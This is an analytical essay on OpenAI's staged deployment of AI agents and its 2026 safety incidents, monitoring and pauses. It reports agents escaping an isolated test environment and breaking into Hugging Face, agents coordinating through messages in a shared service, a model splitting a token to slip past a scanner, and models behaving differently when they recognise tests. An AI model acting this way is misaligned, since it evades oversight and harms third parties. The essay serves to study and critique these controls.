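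The examples of low-severity misses show how much depends on OpenAI's judgement of severity. In one, the model explored other machines on the company's systems without a good reason and tried unsuccessfully to enter some that belonged to other employees. OpenAI had previously paused access because of the same kind of behaviour. In another, the model issued a command to stop every process it had permission to stop on its machine. Neither incident seems to have caused serious damage, but the second was harmless only because the command happened to time out.

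OpenAI then restored limited access. Several weeks later, it had seen no serious attempt to get around the safeguards and was adjusting them to interrupt users less often. Several quiet weeks with a limited group of users are mildly encouraging, especially since OpenAI was watching closely.

Only part of this episode counts as learning from deployment. The NanoGPT upload happened in an evaluation, so OpenAI could have discovered it without giving staff access. But the replayed failures came from environments where staff were using the model, and the company changed its tests, training and monitoring in response. Staff are sensible first users because OpenAI can observe their work and withdraw the model from all of them at once. They are less useful for learning how a fraudster or an inexperienced customer would use it.

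### The Hugging Face incident

On the day OpenAI published this account, it found evidence that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. The company had been testing how well GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research model, which it never intended to release, could exploit security flaws. The agents escaped from an environment meant to isolate them from the internet, inferred that Hugging Face might have the answers to the test, and broke into its systems to get them.

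According to OpenAI's technical report of 26 August, the agents reached the internet on 8 July and compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July. They copied private code and gained access to some internal data. Hugging Face later reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). OpenAI found no effect on its own customers' data.

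OpenAI was not releasing the research model, so a more gradual release would not have prevented this. The Preparedness Framework did not help either, because OpenAI required safeguards during development only for models rated Critical.

The test served a safety purpose, since a developer needs to know what a model can do before deciding how to release it. OpenAI had switched off the protections that normally block hacking so that it could measure the models' full abilities. In its first statement on the incident, OpenAI (2026) said it had also deliberately left off the safeguards it had just developed for long-running models. OpenAI had learned to protect staff who used a long-running model, but it did not apply that lesson to a test in which the models were more dangerous.

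OpenAI's monitoring of models' written reasoning had a similar gap. It had concentrated on staff's use of coding agents and paid less attention to research runs. Iterative deployment normally applies lessons from one release to the next, wider one, but here the company needed to apply them to an earlier stage.

OpenAI had also received several warnings. In May, agents in training began leaving messages for one another in a shared internal service, and a team at the company noticed this and some forbidden internet access. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert. Staff who responded traced it to a cybersecurity test but advised that the test did not need to stop. In early July the agents' activity crashed the shared service, and OpenAI discovered that the agents had taken control of it. The company rebuilt the service and resumed cybersecurity tests on 7 July, but agents reached the internet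 again the next day.

OpenAI had observations but failed at the diagnosis step of the five-step loop. It fixed the weaknesses it had found, but the leaders responsible for its response did not yet understand why it mattered that agents were working together. The company later acknowledged that some early signals could have led it to act sooner.

The agents regained internet access on 8 July, but OpenAI did not receive the alert that led it to discover the break-in until 11 days later. By then, Hugging Face had stopped the intrusion and announced it publicly. The Decoder reported that Hugging Face had contacted the FBI before OpenAI realised that its models were responsible.

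The agents' persistence contributed to the incident, as it had to the NanoGPT upload. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved, some of which may have been impossible. These 198 made up 22 per cent of the test but 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed in their messages. OpenAI also found that agents were more likely to join the exchange when it let them reason for longer.

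OpenAI says its newer monitoring system would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. It also found in early experiments that Auto-review would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run it checked. But OpenAI had already studied this incident in detail, so these results are weak evidence of how well either system would catch unfamiliar failures.

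Outsiders examined part of the incident for METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI models, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent a total of six days at OpenAI. They took no payment from the company. Redwood Research explains that they focused mostly on 7 to 13 July and did not examine the earlier incidents in training, OpenAI's own investigation or its planned fixes. Their review therefore cannot establish why OpenAI missed the warnings or whether its fixes are adequate. Before publishing the review, METR had called for independent investigations into the root causes of misbehaviour by AI agents, The Decoder reported.

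### The August pause

After the break-in, OpenAI stopped research in which its most advanced models could run code or use tools with a route to the internet, and it reviewed each kind of work before allowing it to resume. On 7 August, OpenAI determined that its next major model, Astra, might have Critical cybersecurity abilities, and it delayed the release. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested that this could be the first time a leading AI developer had committed to slowing one of its own models over cyber risk. Astra had not taken part in the attack on Hugging Face, but a different unreleased model from the same family had gained unauthorised access to OpenAI's systems on 19 July.

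On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. It was also holding back its largest planned reinforcement learning run, and would meanwhile use smaller runs to observe the models' behaviour, check the safeguards and gather more evidence of alignment.

This applies iterative deployment to training, with small runs in place of limited releases. It has the same weakness, because the large run may produce behaviour that the small runs did not.

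OpenAI also extended its monitoring to all reinforcement learning and tests in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. The system is meant to issue an alert within 30 minutes of finding something concerning. If it finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff should pause the work unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

OpenAI estimated that monitoring adds about 20 per cent to the computing needed to run the monitored models. Rivals that skip it could therefore do more research with the same machines, which makes it harder for any one company to keep monitoring voluntarily.

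OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August, ten days after announcing the hold. It said the new safety and security requirements were in place, but did not say how much evidence of alignment it had required. Outsiders can see that OpenAI was willing to stop, but not whether it met a fixed standard before resuming. The same problem arose when OpenAI replaced the launch restrictions on ChatGPT agent.

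OpenAI soon added some of the new safeguards to its public products. It released Astra with a monitor similar to the one it uses for staff. The monitor checks the model's reasoning and actions and can stop actions that may be unauthorised. In ChatGPT and Codex, the user may then have to review the action before the task continues, while in the API the task stops. OpenAI warned that the monitor would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including long tasks unrelated to cybersecurity.

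OpenAI showed more clearly here how experience led to a safeguard than it did with Operator or ChatGPT agent. The company saw failures in internal use, built a monitor in response, and included a similar monitor in a product. It also tested how models react when Auto-review denies a request. Astra never tried to get around the denial, but this was a test of a known failure, not a record of customers' use.

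Not every other company accepted OpenAI's pause as a standard to follow. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that Anthropic said its own guardrails prevent the misbehaviour that might require such a pause. It also noted that every major AI laboratory had recently reported cyber incidents, which is a reason to treat Anthropic's confidence with caution. Anthropic had once promised to pause training if a model's abilities outgrew the company's control over it, but withdrew that commitment in February 2026.

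### The September pause

On 20 September, soon after OpenAI expanded its monitoring, an agent in training used a misconfigured part of the company's network to send questions to an outside chatbot. The monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes, and a person began to investigate three minutes later, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report on OpenAI's later safety measures. It took two and a half hours to stop the work.

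Detection took 15 minutes, down from 11 days in July. The two failures differed, so the comparison is rough, but OpenAI had clearly become better at noticing when a model had forbidden internet access. It did less well at stopping the work. If the alert concerned a critical boundary, staff took about two hours longer than OpenAI's August rule allowed for resolving doubt.

OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October while it investigated. It then blocked the route at two independent layers so that a single mistake would not reopen it.

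The company also built a central system called Control Room, which can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order, even if researchers did not build a way to stop the model into their own programs. OpenAI now also stops a job automatically when its monitors detect that a model has reached the internet. This change may matter more, because Control Room speeds up the process only after staff have recognised a problem and decided to act.

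The September incident is a better example of the loop than the one in July. OpenAI detected a limited failure, stopped comparable work and changed the system before continuing. But it found the failure during training, before staff or customers had the model, so the episode supports close monitoring more than early release.

### Safety cases and a review at each stage

On 28 September, during this pause, OpenAI published guidelines for safety cases covering frontier training. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries have long used such arguments. OpenAI wants developers to produce documentation before continuing a frontier run, and ideally this documentation would amount to a full safety case.

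A safety case breaks a broad claim into smaller ones that people can check. For a training run, the broad claim might be that the model will not harm anyone outside the company. Three smaller claims could support it:

- The model has no route to the internet.
- If it finds one, staff will know within minutes.
- Staff can then stop the model before it does serious harm.

The developer would need evidence for each claim, such as the results of attempts to break the isolation and timings from drills. A reviewer could then challenge a particular claim instead of arguing about whether the model is generally safe. In this example, the September incident would have disproved the first claim, supported the second and cast doubt on the third.

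With iterative deployment, a developer can start with a small release and use the failures to decide what to fix. A safety case requires the developer to explain before that release why its failures will be tolerable. Evidence from limited use can still strengthen the case for a wider release, but a lack of earlier incidents would not be enough by itself.

OpenAI described safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and was still developing a framework for them. It conceded that making them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power would be difficult because new complexity emerges at each level of AI capability. This is in tension with its March 2025 argument that each system resembles the one before.

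In November OpenAI set out how it manages risks from training to public release. A model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before the model moves to the next stage. The main protections change as the model moves into wider use.

| Stage | Where OpenAI uses the model | Main protections |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Isolated environments for training and testing | Isolation and monitoring |
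| Staff use | Everyday work outside those environments | Alignment training, automatic filters and monitoring |
| Public release | Products for individuals and organisations | Alignment training, automatic filters and later investigation of misuse |

OpenAI considers the move to staff use a major change in risk, 日本時事新聞 reported. The model can then reach the internet and the company's Slack messages, source code and internal systems. Beforehand, OpenAI tests whether the model gets around restrictions and whether monitors can recognise its misbehaviour. It also replays past Codex sessions to see how the model would act in ordinary work. Staff who use Codex must normally keep Auto-review on.

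Before public release, OpenAI runs more tests and re-examines the alerts from staff use for signs that the model's behaviour has changed. Staff use therefore provides evidence for the release decision as well as a trial of the product. For its most capable models, OpenAI also brings in outside testers.

OpenAI relies on several sources of evidence. Its *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes several layers of automated monitoring, followed by human investigation. *How we measure alignment* (2026), published on 3 December, combines fixed tests, monitoring during training and staff use, and deliberate attempts to expose misbehaviour.

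The new process is much more specific than the doctrine of March 2025, but OpenAI still decides whether a model passes. Its internal Safety Advisory Group may examine decisions at each stage, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees the process. The company has promised to investigate safeguard failures even when they cause no harm, and any employee can propose that it disclose an incident. If staff disagree about disclosure, the Safety Advisory Group decides. Outsiders would learn more if OpenAI also published the evidence behind its reviews, including the reviews that a model failed.

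### Outside reactions to a withheld release

Separately from the pauses in training, OpenAI withheld a new model from release in late September because of safety concerns, including whether the model stayed within what users had authorised and reported its actions accurately. Several academics welcomed the decision in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, a collection of comments for journalists.

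Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford thought it was great news that companies would stop a release when safety tests fell short, but he wanted independent oversight of those decisions. He also warned that training a model to do better on the tests that revealed a problem does not necessarily remove the cause. His warning applies to OpenAI's tests based on the NanoGPT and Hugging Face failures.

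Denis Newman-Griffis of the University of Sheffield was more sceptical of voluntary pauses. He argued that the aim should be enforceable government rules for managing the risks, not slower development. A company can end its own pause whenever it chooses, and the public has little way to judge whether that decision was right.

Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, compared withholding the model to refusing to sell a car whose brakes sometimes fail. He also said that tests of individual agents cannot always predict how a group will behave, and cited the Hugging Face incident as a reason for concern. This is a particular problem for staged deployment because research can involve larger groups of agents than the public product does. OpenAI used 10,000 agents in its work on the Navier–Stokes problem in mathematics. Staff who each use a few agents for everyday tasks may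 never see the failures that such a group could produce, and the company may already have run its largest group before staff use begins.

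## Whether lessons from weaker agents apply to stronger ones

OpenAI has already replaced most of the agents it learned from, including Operator, ChatGPT agent and the first version of Codex. Iterative deployment works as a safety method only if those lessons also make later, more capable agents safer. The argument that they do depends on four premises:

1. Capability grows in steps small enough that each system is much like the last.
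2. The next system's failures will resemble the current system's.
3. The developer can see early failures, and people can recover from them.
4. The developer fixes the causes before taking the next step.

OpenAI openly stated the premise about steady growth in March 2025, and the method makes little sense without the other three premises. It also warned against assuming that current training methods will produce well-behaved models by default, because insights from earlier models are "useful but not definitive" for future ones. OpenAI and its critics therefore agree that some lessons will not carry over, but they disagree about how much that matters.

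### Steady progress and sudden failures

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, accepted in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy* that releasing models in stages helps for now, but thought OpenAI's assumption of continuous progress was far too strong. He expects what he calls phase changes, points at which existing precautions stop working or no longer match the threat. He thought GPT-3, GPT-4, the reasoning model o1 and deep research were all plausible past examples.

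Precautions can fail suddenly even when a model improves gradually. Suppose that each attempt to escape a sandbox has an independent 1 per cent chance of success. A model that gives up after three attempts will escape about 3 per cent of the time, but one that makes 300 attempts will escape about 95 per cent of the time (1 − 0.99^300), even if it is no better at hacking. Similarly, OpenAI's persistent model took an hour in 2026 to get through a sandbox that had stopped its predecessors.

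Mowshowitz's larger worry is that safeguards will fail just as the consequences become more serious, because the same abilities cause both. For example, the hacking skills of the agents that attacked Hugging Face helped them both escape from OpenAI's test environment and do damage outside it.

### How closely successive models resemble each other

Some of the best evidence for OpenAI's view is that experience with one chat model is a good guide to the next when they are released a few months apart. Williams and colleagues used a simulation to predict how often GPT-5.4 would misbehave in 20 ways, and compared its predictions with the assumption that the rates would stay the same as GPT-5.2's. The simulation did better in only 11 of the 20 categories and was no more accurate overall, largely because GPT-5.4 misbehaved about as often as GPT-5.2 in many of them.

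But the simple forecast is less useful when the rate changes a lot, which is when a developer most needs a warning. The simulation was more accurate in eight of the 11 categories where the rate changed by at least half. A newer model can also behave worse than its predecessor. When OpenAI replayed its staff's coding sessions before releasing GPT-5.5, the new model was more misaligned than GPT-5.4 in most categories.

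OpenAI has measured how consistently its models follow the Model Spec, its published rules for their behaviour. Among models that answer quickly, compliance rose from 72 per cent for GPT-4o to 82 per cent for GPT-5 Instant and 84 per cent for GPT-5.3 Instant. Among reasoning models, it rose from 80 per cent for o3 to 89 per cent for GPT-5 Thinking, then fell to 87 per cent for GPT-5.4 Thinking. These results suggest that much of what OpenAI has learned about training carries over between generations. But they cover behaviour in general and provide little evidence about rare, serious failures by agents.

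Later training can also undo a fix. In 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, studied a method of training models not to act covertly. According to The Decoder, further training aimed only at performance eroded the improvement. In another experiment, the researchers gave a model a hidden goal to sabotage a hypothetical GPT-5. Safety training suppressed the goal, but adversarial prompts brought it back. Developers train each new generation heavily for performance, so they cannot assume that a fix made in the previous one still works.

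In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, judged most current language models to be pretty well aligned but remained very worried about future ones.

### Which lessons should last

OpenAI's lessons from its agents concern infrastructure, human users or model behaviour, and there is no reason to expect them all to last equally long.

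Lessons about the general design of infrastructure should stay valid longest as agents become more capable. Complete logs, two independent barriers between a model and the internet, and a central way to stop the model are useful whatever the reason for its misbehaviour. OpenAI could pause its persistent model because only staff were using it, on systems the company controlled. The same arrangement should work for a more capable model as long as that model cannot interfere with the controls.

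Particular barriers stay useful for less time, because a stronger model may find a way past them. In a case OpenAI described in July 2026, a scanner blocked the persistent model from using an authentication token, a kind of digital key. The model split the token into two disguised fragments and rejoined them while its program was running, so the scanner never detected the whole token. The scanner's design had become outdated, but OpenAI's conclusion that monitors should examine a whole sequence of actions will probably stay useful for longer.

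Lessons about human weaknesses should also still apply to stronger agents, because people change much more slowly than models. Approval fatigue affected both OpenAI's staff and the testers in Anthropic's experiment, and a better agent may make it worse by giving users less reason to look for mistakes.

OpenAI can apply what it has learned about users' inattention to stronger agents more safely than any evidence that users can catch mistakes. Geoffrey Fowler could tell that Operator had misread the price of an internet plan because he knew what he was paying and could look at the page. A user supervising an agent that has worked for two days on a difficult research problem may not be able to tell whether its work is sound.

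Lessons about how models behave are the most likely to stop applying as models change. In OpenAI's 2025 tests, resistance to attacks that fetch private data improved when Operator moved to o3 and then declined with ChatGPT agent. But some weaknesses persist when their cause remains. Prompt injection has affected every generation of OpenAI's agents because they all receive the user's request and the attacker's text in the same context. Developers can expect that weakness to continue until they change this design.

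OpenAI's ability to monitor what its models write as they reason may not last. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reported that models had little control over this written reasoning. The company found this reassuring because such models will have trouble hiding a plan from a monitor that reads their reasoning.

Eight months later, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) examined two abilities that could make such monitoring less effective. The first, solving problems without writing out the reasoning, improves as models get better at predicting text and with some changes to their architecture. The second, controlling what the written reasoning contains, can increase with reinforcement learning and training on text produced by other models. Although these abilities are imperfect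 measures of how easily people can monitor a model, OpenAI concluded that monitoring through written reasoning will become harder as it builds more intelligent systems.

The March finding may have been correct for the models of the time, but OpenAI's own research now suggests that the company should not rely on it for later models. This matters for its current products because the monitor OpenAI released with Astra checks the model's reasoning as well as its actions.

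### What a clean record can prove

Suppose OpenAI gives a new agent to a limited group and sees no serious failures in n sessions. If each session independently has the same chance p of a serious failure, the chance of seeing none is (1 − p)^n. The 95 per cent upper bound on p is the value that makes this chance 5 per cent. For large n, this bound is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

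After 10,000 sessions without a serious failure, the upper bound on the rate of serious failures is 3 in 10,000, or 0.03 per cent. At that rate, 10 million sessions would produce 3,000 serious failures. The true number could be much lower, even zero, but 10,000 sessions are too few to rule out 3,000.

| Sessions without a serious failure | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures this would allow in 10 million sessions |
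|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1 in 3,333 | 3,000 |
| 1 million | 1 in 333,333 | 30 |
| 30 million | 1 in 10 million | 1 |

The bound holds only if the developer notices every failure. If its monitoring catches only half, the bound doubles to about 6/n, which would allow 6,000 failures in 10 million sessions. The sessions must also be independent. If 100 employees each run 100 similar tasks, the evidence may be closer to 100 trials than to 10,000, and the bound could be as high as 3 per cent. OpenAI did not say how many sessions its quiet weeks with the persistent model covered, so outsiders cannot calculate a bound for that model.

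The bound also applies only to the system that produced the record. A new model has its own failure rate, and the old sessions are evidence about that rate only to the extent that the two models behave alike. The calculation assumes that they do, which is one of the premises in dispute.

More obviously, the bound no longer holds when an agent gains new tools. An agent without email access can't email a private message to a stranger, however many sessions it runs. Its record therefore provides no direct evidence about how often it will make that mistake once it has access.

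Longer tasks weaken the bound even if nothing else changes. Suppose the 10,000 sessions had 50 steps each, or 500,000 steps in total. The upper bound on the failure rate per step is then 3 in 500,000. If the next agent has the same failure rate per step but takes 5,000 steps per task, up to about 3 per cent of its tasks could include a serious failure, a hundred times the original bound. This estimate may still be too low, because it assumes that a model is as reliable at step 4,000 as at step 40, and OpenAI's models tended to forget instructions during long tasks.

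### When a model recognises a test

Developers rely on these records partly because tests before release don't reliably predict how a model will behave afterwards. Models increasingly recognise when they are being tested, and may behave differently as a result. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, points out that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all use test results to decide when a model needs stronger safeguards. A model that behaves well only during tests could therefore pass without being safe.

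In their 2025 study of covert behaviour, OpenAI and Apollo found evidence that a model behaves differently when it recognises a test. When they removed signs of test awareness from the model's reasoning, it took more covert actions, and when they added such signs, it took fewer. Some of the apparent benefit of the safety training may therefore have come from the model recognising the test.

Test awareness can also make a model look more dangerous than it is. Gravity7's *The Evaluative Other* describes research at Google DeepMind in which Gemini took more unethical actions when it interpreted an artificial scenario as a puzzle or a hacking game. In one case it reasoned that blackmail was the puzzle's intended solution. A developer therefore cannot correct for test awareness just by assuming that every model is somewhat more dangerous than its test results suggest.

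It is hard to tell how quickly test awareness is increasing. Forkast reported that Apollo found explicit mentions of being tested in 16 per cent of samples from GPT-5.6 Sol, compared with 43 per cent for an earlier version of GPT-5.5. Sol may have been less aware of the tests or may just have mentioned them less often.

Anthropic tries to avoid this ambiguity by examining a model's internal activity as well as its words. In 43 per cent of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, the internal evidence suggested that awareness of a test had influenced a significant choice, compared with 32 to 36 per cent for three earlier models (cheema, 2026). In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema, who writes on the forum LessWrong, criticised Anthropic for giving little or no estimate of whether this awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. Without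 that information, it is unclear how much to trust the audit's other results.

In *How we measure alignment*, OpenAI treats test awareness as a limitation of fixed tests and discusses it alongside external validity, or how well a test result predicts behaviour outside the test. OpenAI also uses deployment simulation, the replay method that Williams and colleagues studied.

### Simulating a release

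Deployment simulation has an advantage over most tests because it uses conversations that real people had. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 whether records came from tests or real use. It classified 5.4 per cent of real conversations and 5.1 per cent of simulated ones as tests, compared with at least 98.9 per cent of the records from each group of traditional tests. A model that cannot tell a simulation from real use has little opportunity to behave better only during the simulation.

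The forecasts are useful but imprecise. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5. If a model misbehaved in ten of every 100,000 messages, a typical forecast would be 15 or about seven. The largest errors were much worse, including the 21-fold underestimate of how often GPT-5.4 used its browser as a calculator.

Much of the error came from differences between the simulated environment and the real product. Williams and colleagues estimated that with a perfect environment, the largest error for GPT-5.4 would have been only about 2.5 times. This is encouraging for OpenAI because improving a simulation is easier than predicting what users will ask next.

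The researchers also used an automated search of simulated conversations to look for unanticipated kinds of misbehaviour. The search would have found the calculator trick before it reached users in GPT-5.1. The trick was the only new form of misalignment they knew of in the ChatGPT conversations they studied, and it was fairly common, so this result is only weak evidence that the method can find rarer problems.

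OpenAI does not expect the method to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. A failure at that rate would occur about 50 times in 10 million messages. A simulation of a million conversations has only about a 10 per cent chance of including a failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations. OpenAI therefore still needs tests that target rare and severe failures, even though models may recognise that they are being tested.

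The method also depends on people using the next model much as they used the last one. If a more capable agent leads them to delegate whole projects instead of single questions, their old conversations will be a poor guide to the new ones.

Outsiders can use a less accurate version of the method. Williams and colleagues tried it with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. Their estimates were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 using OpenAI's recent data. That is accurate enough for a rough independent check on a chat model, but they did not show that public data would work as well for agents.

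### Fixing problems in time

Even a lesson that applies to stronger agents is of limited use if it arrives too late. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found that AI time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months, in a METR report titled *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. Time horizons were about an hour in March 2025, when OpenAI published its argument for iterative deployment. By November 2026, public models could reach up to 27 hours on a newer and harder set of tasks.

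OpenAI released ChatGPT agent almost six months after Operator. If the length of tasks that agents can complete keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it grows by a factor of 2^(6/3.6), or about 3.2, during a six-month cycle of release and repair. The developer would then be applying lessons from one-day tasks to an agent that can handle three-day tasks.

This pace also limits how much statistical evidence a developer can collect. At 100,000 comparable sessions a day, a developer would need about ten months to collect the 30 million sessions required to rule out a failure rate above about one in 10 million. By then, time horizons would have grown almost sevenfold, and the developer would probably have replaced the model.

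The doubling time seems fairly reliable. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data to account for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people, and the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis. With an error of that size, horizons would grow by a factor of between 2.9 and 3.6 over six months. The horizons themselves were less certain, and ErnestScribbler could not test for one possible bias that might affect the doubling time.

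A stronger objection is that METR's tasks differ from ordinary work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared projections based on METR's results with data from inside OpenAI and Google. The projected length of tasks that models can complete 80 per cent of the time was 33 times what OpenAI observed in real work and 41 times Google's figure. The length OpenAI observed also grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the projections implied. If Naam is right, developers have more time to learn how agents behave in everyday use.

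However, the most alarming failures of 2026, the NanoGPT upload and the attack on Hugging Face, happened during tests with clear goals rather than in everyday use. Those tests are closer to METR's tasks than to messy office work. Agents may rapidly get better at pursuing a well-defined goal past the limits their developer set, even if they make slow progress at replacing employees.

Developers can also fix some problems in much less than six months. OpenAI updated Operator's injection monitor within a day of learning about new attacks, and a company can change a network setting even faster. Retraining a model and checking that the new behaviour lasts takes longer. OpenAI can change safeguards outside the model without waiting for the next release, which is another reason to value them.

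### Failures that people cannot undo

Iterative deployment assumes that someone will be able to correct early failures. Mowshowitz argued that a developer with serious doubts about a system's safety should not resolve them by releasing it, particularly if the release may be irreversible. For example, a model might copy itself to computers outside the company's control.

He also thought a company could responsibly move much faster if it offered a model through a service it could switch off than if it published the model's files. OpenAI's agents have mostly run on models it controls this way, and the company has been able to withdraw the agents. But it could not undo everything they had already done, such as deleting files that had no backup.

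OpenAI's main protection against irreversible failures is to use several safeguards at once. It compares this to aviation and nuclear power, where an accident requires every layer of protection to fail. If each of four independent safeguards stops 90 per cent of dangerous actions, one in 10,000 will get past all four. Mowshowitz doubted that the safeguards would remain independent against a very capable model, because the skills that defeat one would help it defeat the others. In the extreme case, where the same dangerous actions get past every safeguard, one in ten would succeed, the same as with a single safeguard.

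Layered safeguards work well against ordinary misuse and accidental errors, the problems most of OpenAI's agents have faced so far. Their success with current agents is therefore weak evidence that they would contain an agent that deliberately tried to evade them.

OpenAI's best reply is that developers learn less about a model if they don't release it. In July 2026 the company wrote that no fixed set of tests can anticipate every behaviour. Its own experience supports this, because its existing tests had missed the persistent model's failures and it found some of them only because staff were using the model. A developer that waits without learning anything may face the same unknown problems later, with a more capable model.

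This is a good argument against keeping a model unused until the developer feels certain about it, but does not show that the public must be the ones to use it. In the July case, a limited group of employees provided the evidence.

Giving outsiders earlier access would also provide evidence without a public launch. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model shortly before release could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo wants outside evaluators to work inside AI companies with the same access as employees. Apollo sells evaluation services, so it has an interest in this proposal, but the timing of the incident supports its case.

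A second reply is that the lessons need not carry over unchanged if the safeguards improve along with the models. OpenAI says it looks for methods that work better as models become more capable, such as using AI to help people find flaws in another model's work. Auto-review could improve too, since a better model may also be a better reviewer. OpenAI acknowledged in 2025 that it had not yet proved that greater intelligence could be used to align systems much smarter than people. Mowshowitz strongly agreed with the aim, but expected some methods that work well today to fail when models are much more capable.

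Mowshowitz is less opposed to OpenAI's position than his criticism might suggest. He believed that OpenAI released models in stages mainly for business reasons, and that this was also the better policy for safety at the time, essentially by coincidence. He thought the approach could work well only if the developer also used it to determine when to stop.

OpenAI showed in 2026 that it is willing to pause. But it paused after something had gone wrong or a model had proved unexpectedly capable, and it has not said what evidence from an ordinary agent product would make it delay the next one. This leaves Miles Brundage's concern about the burden of proof largely unanswered for those products.

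Such decisions can be easier to check if outsiders examine the tests behind them. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, published in November 2026 by the AI research organisation Transluce, described a six-week project in which Transluce staff would work at OpenAI and review its internal alignment tests. They planned to assess how well the tests capture deception, manipulation and attempts to game a task's scoring, and to publish their conclusions.
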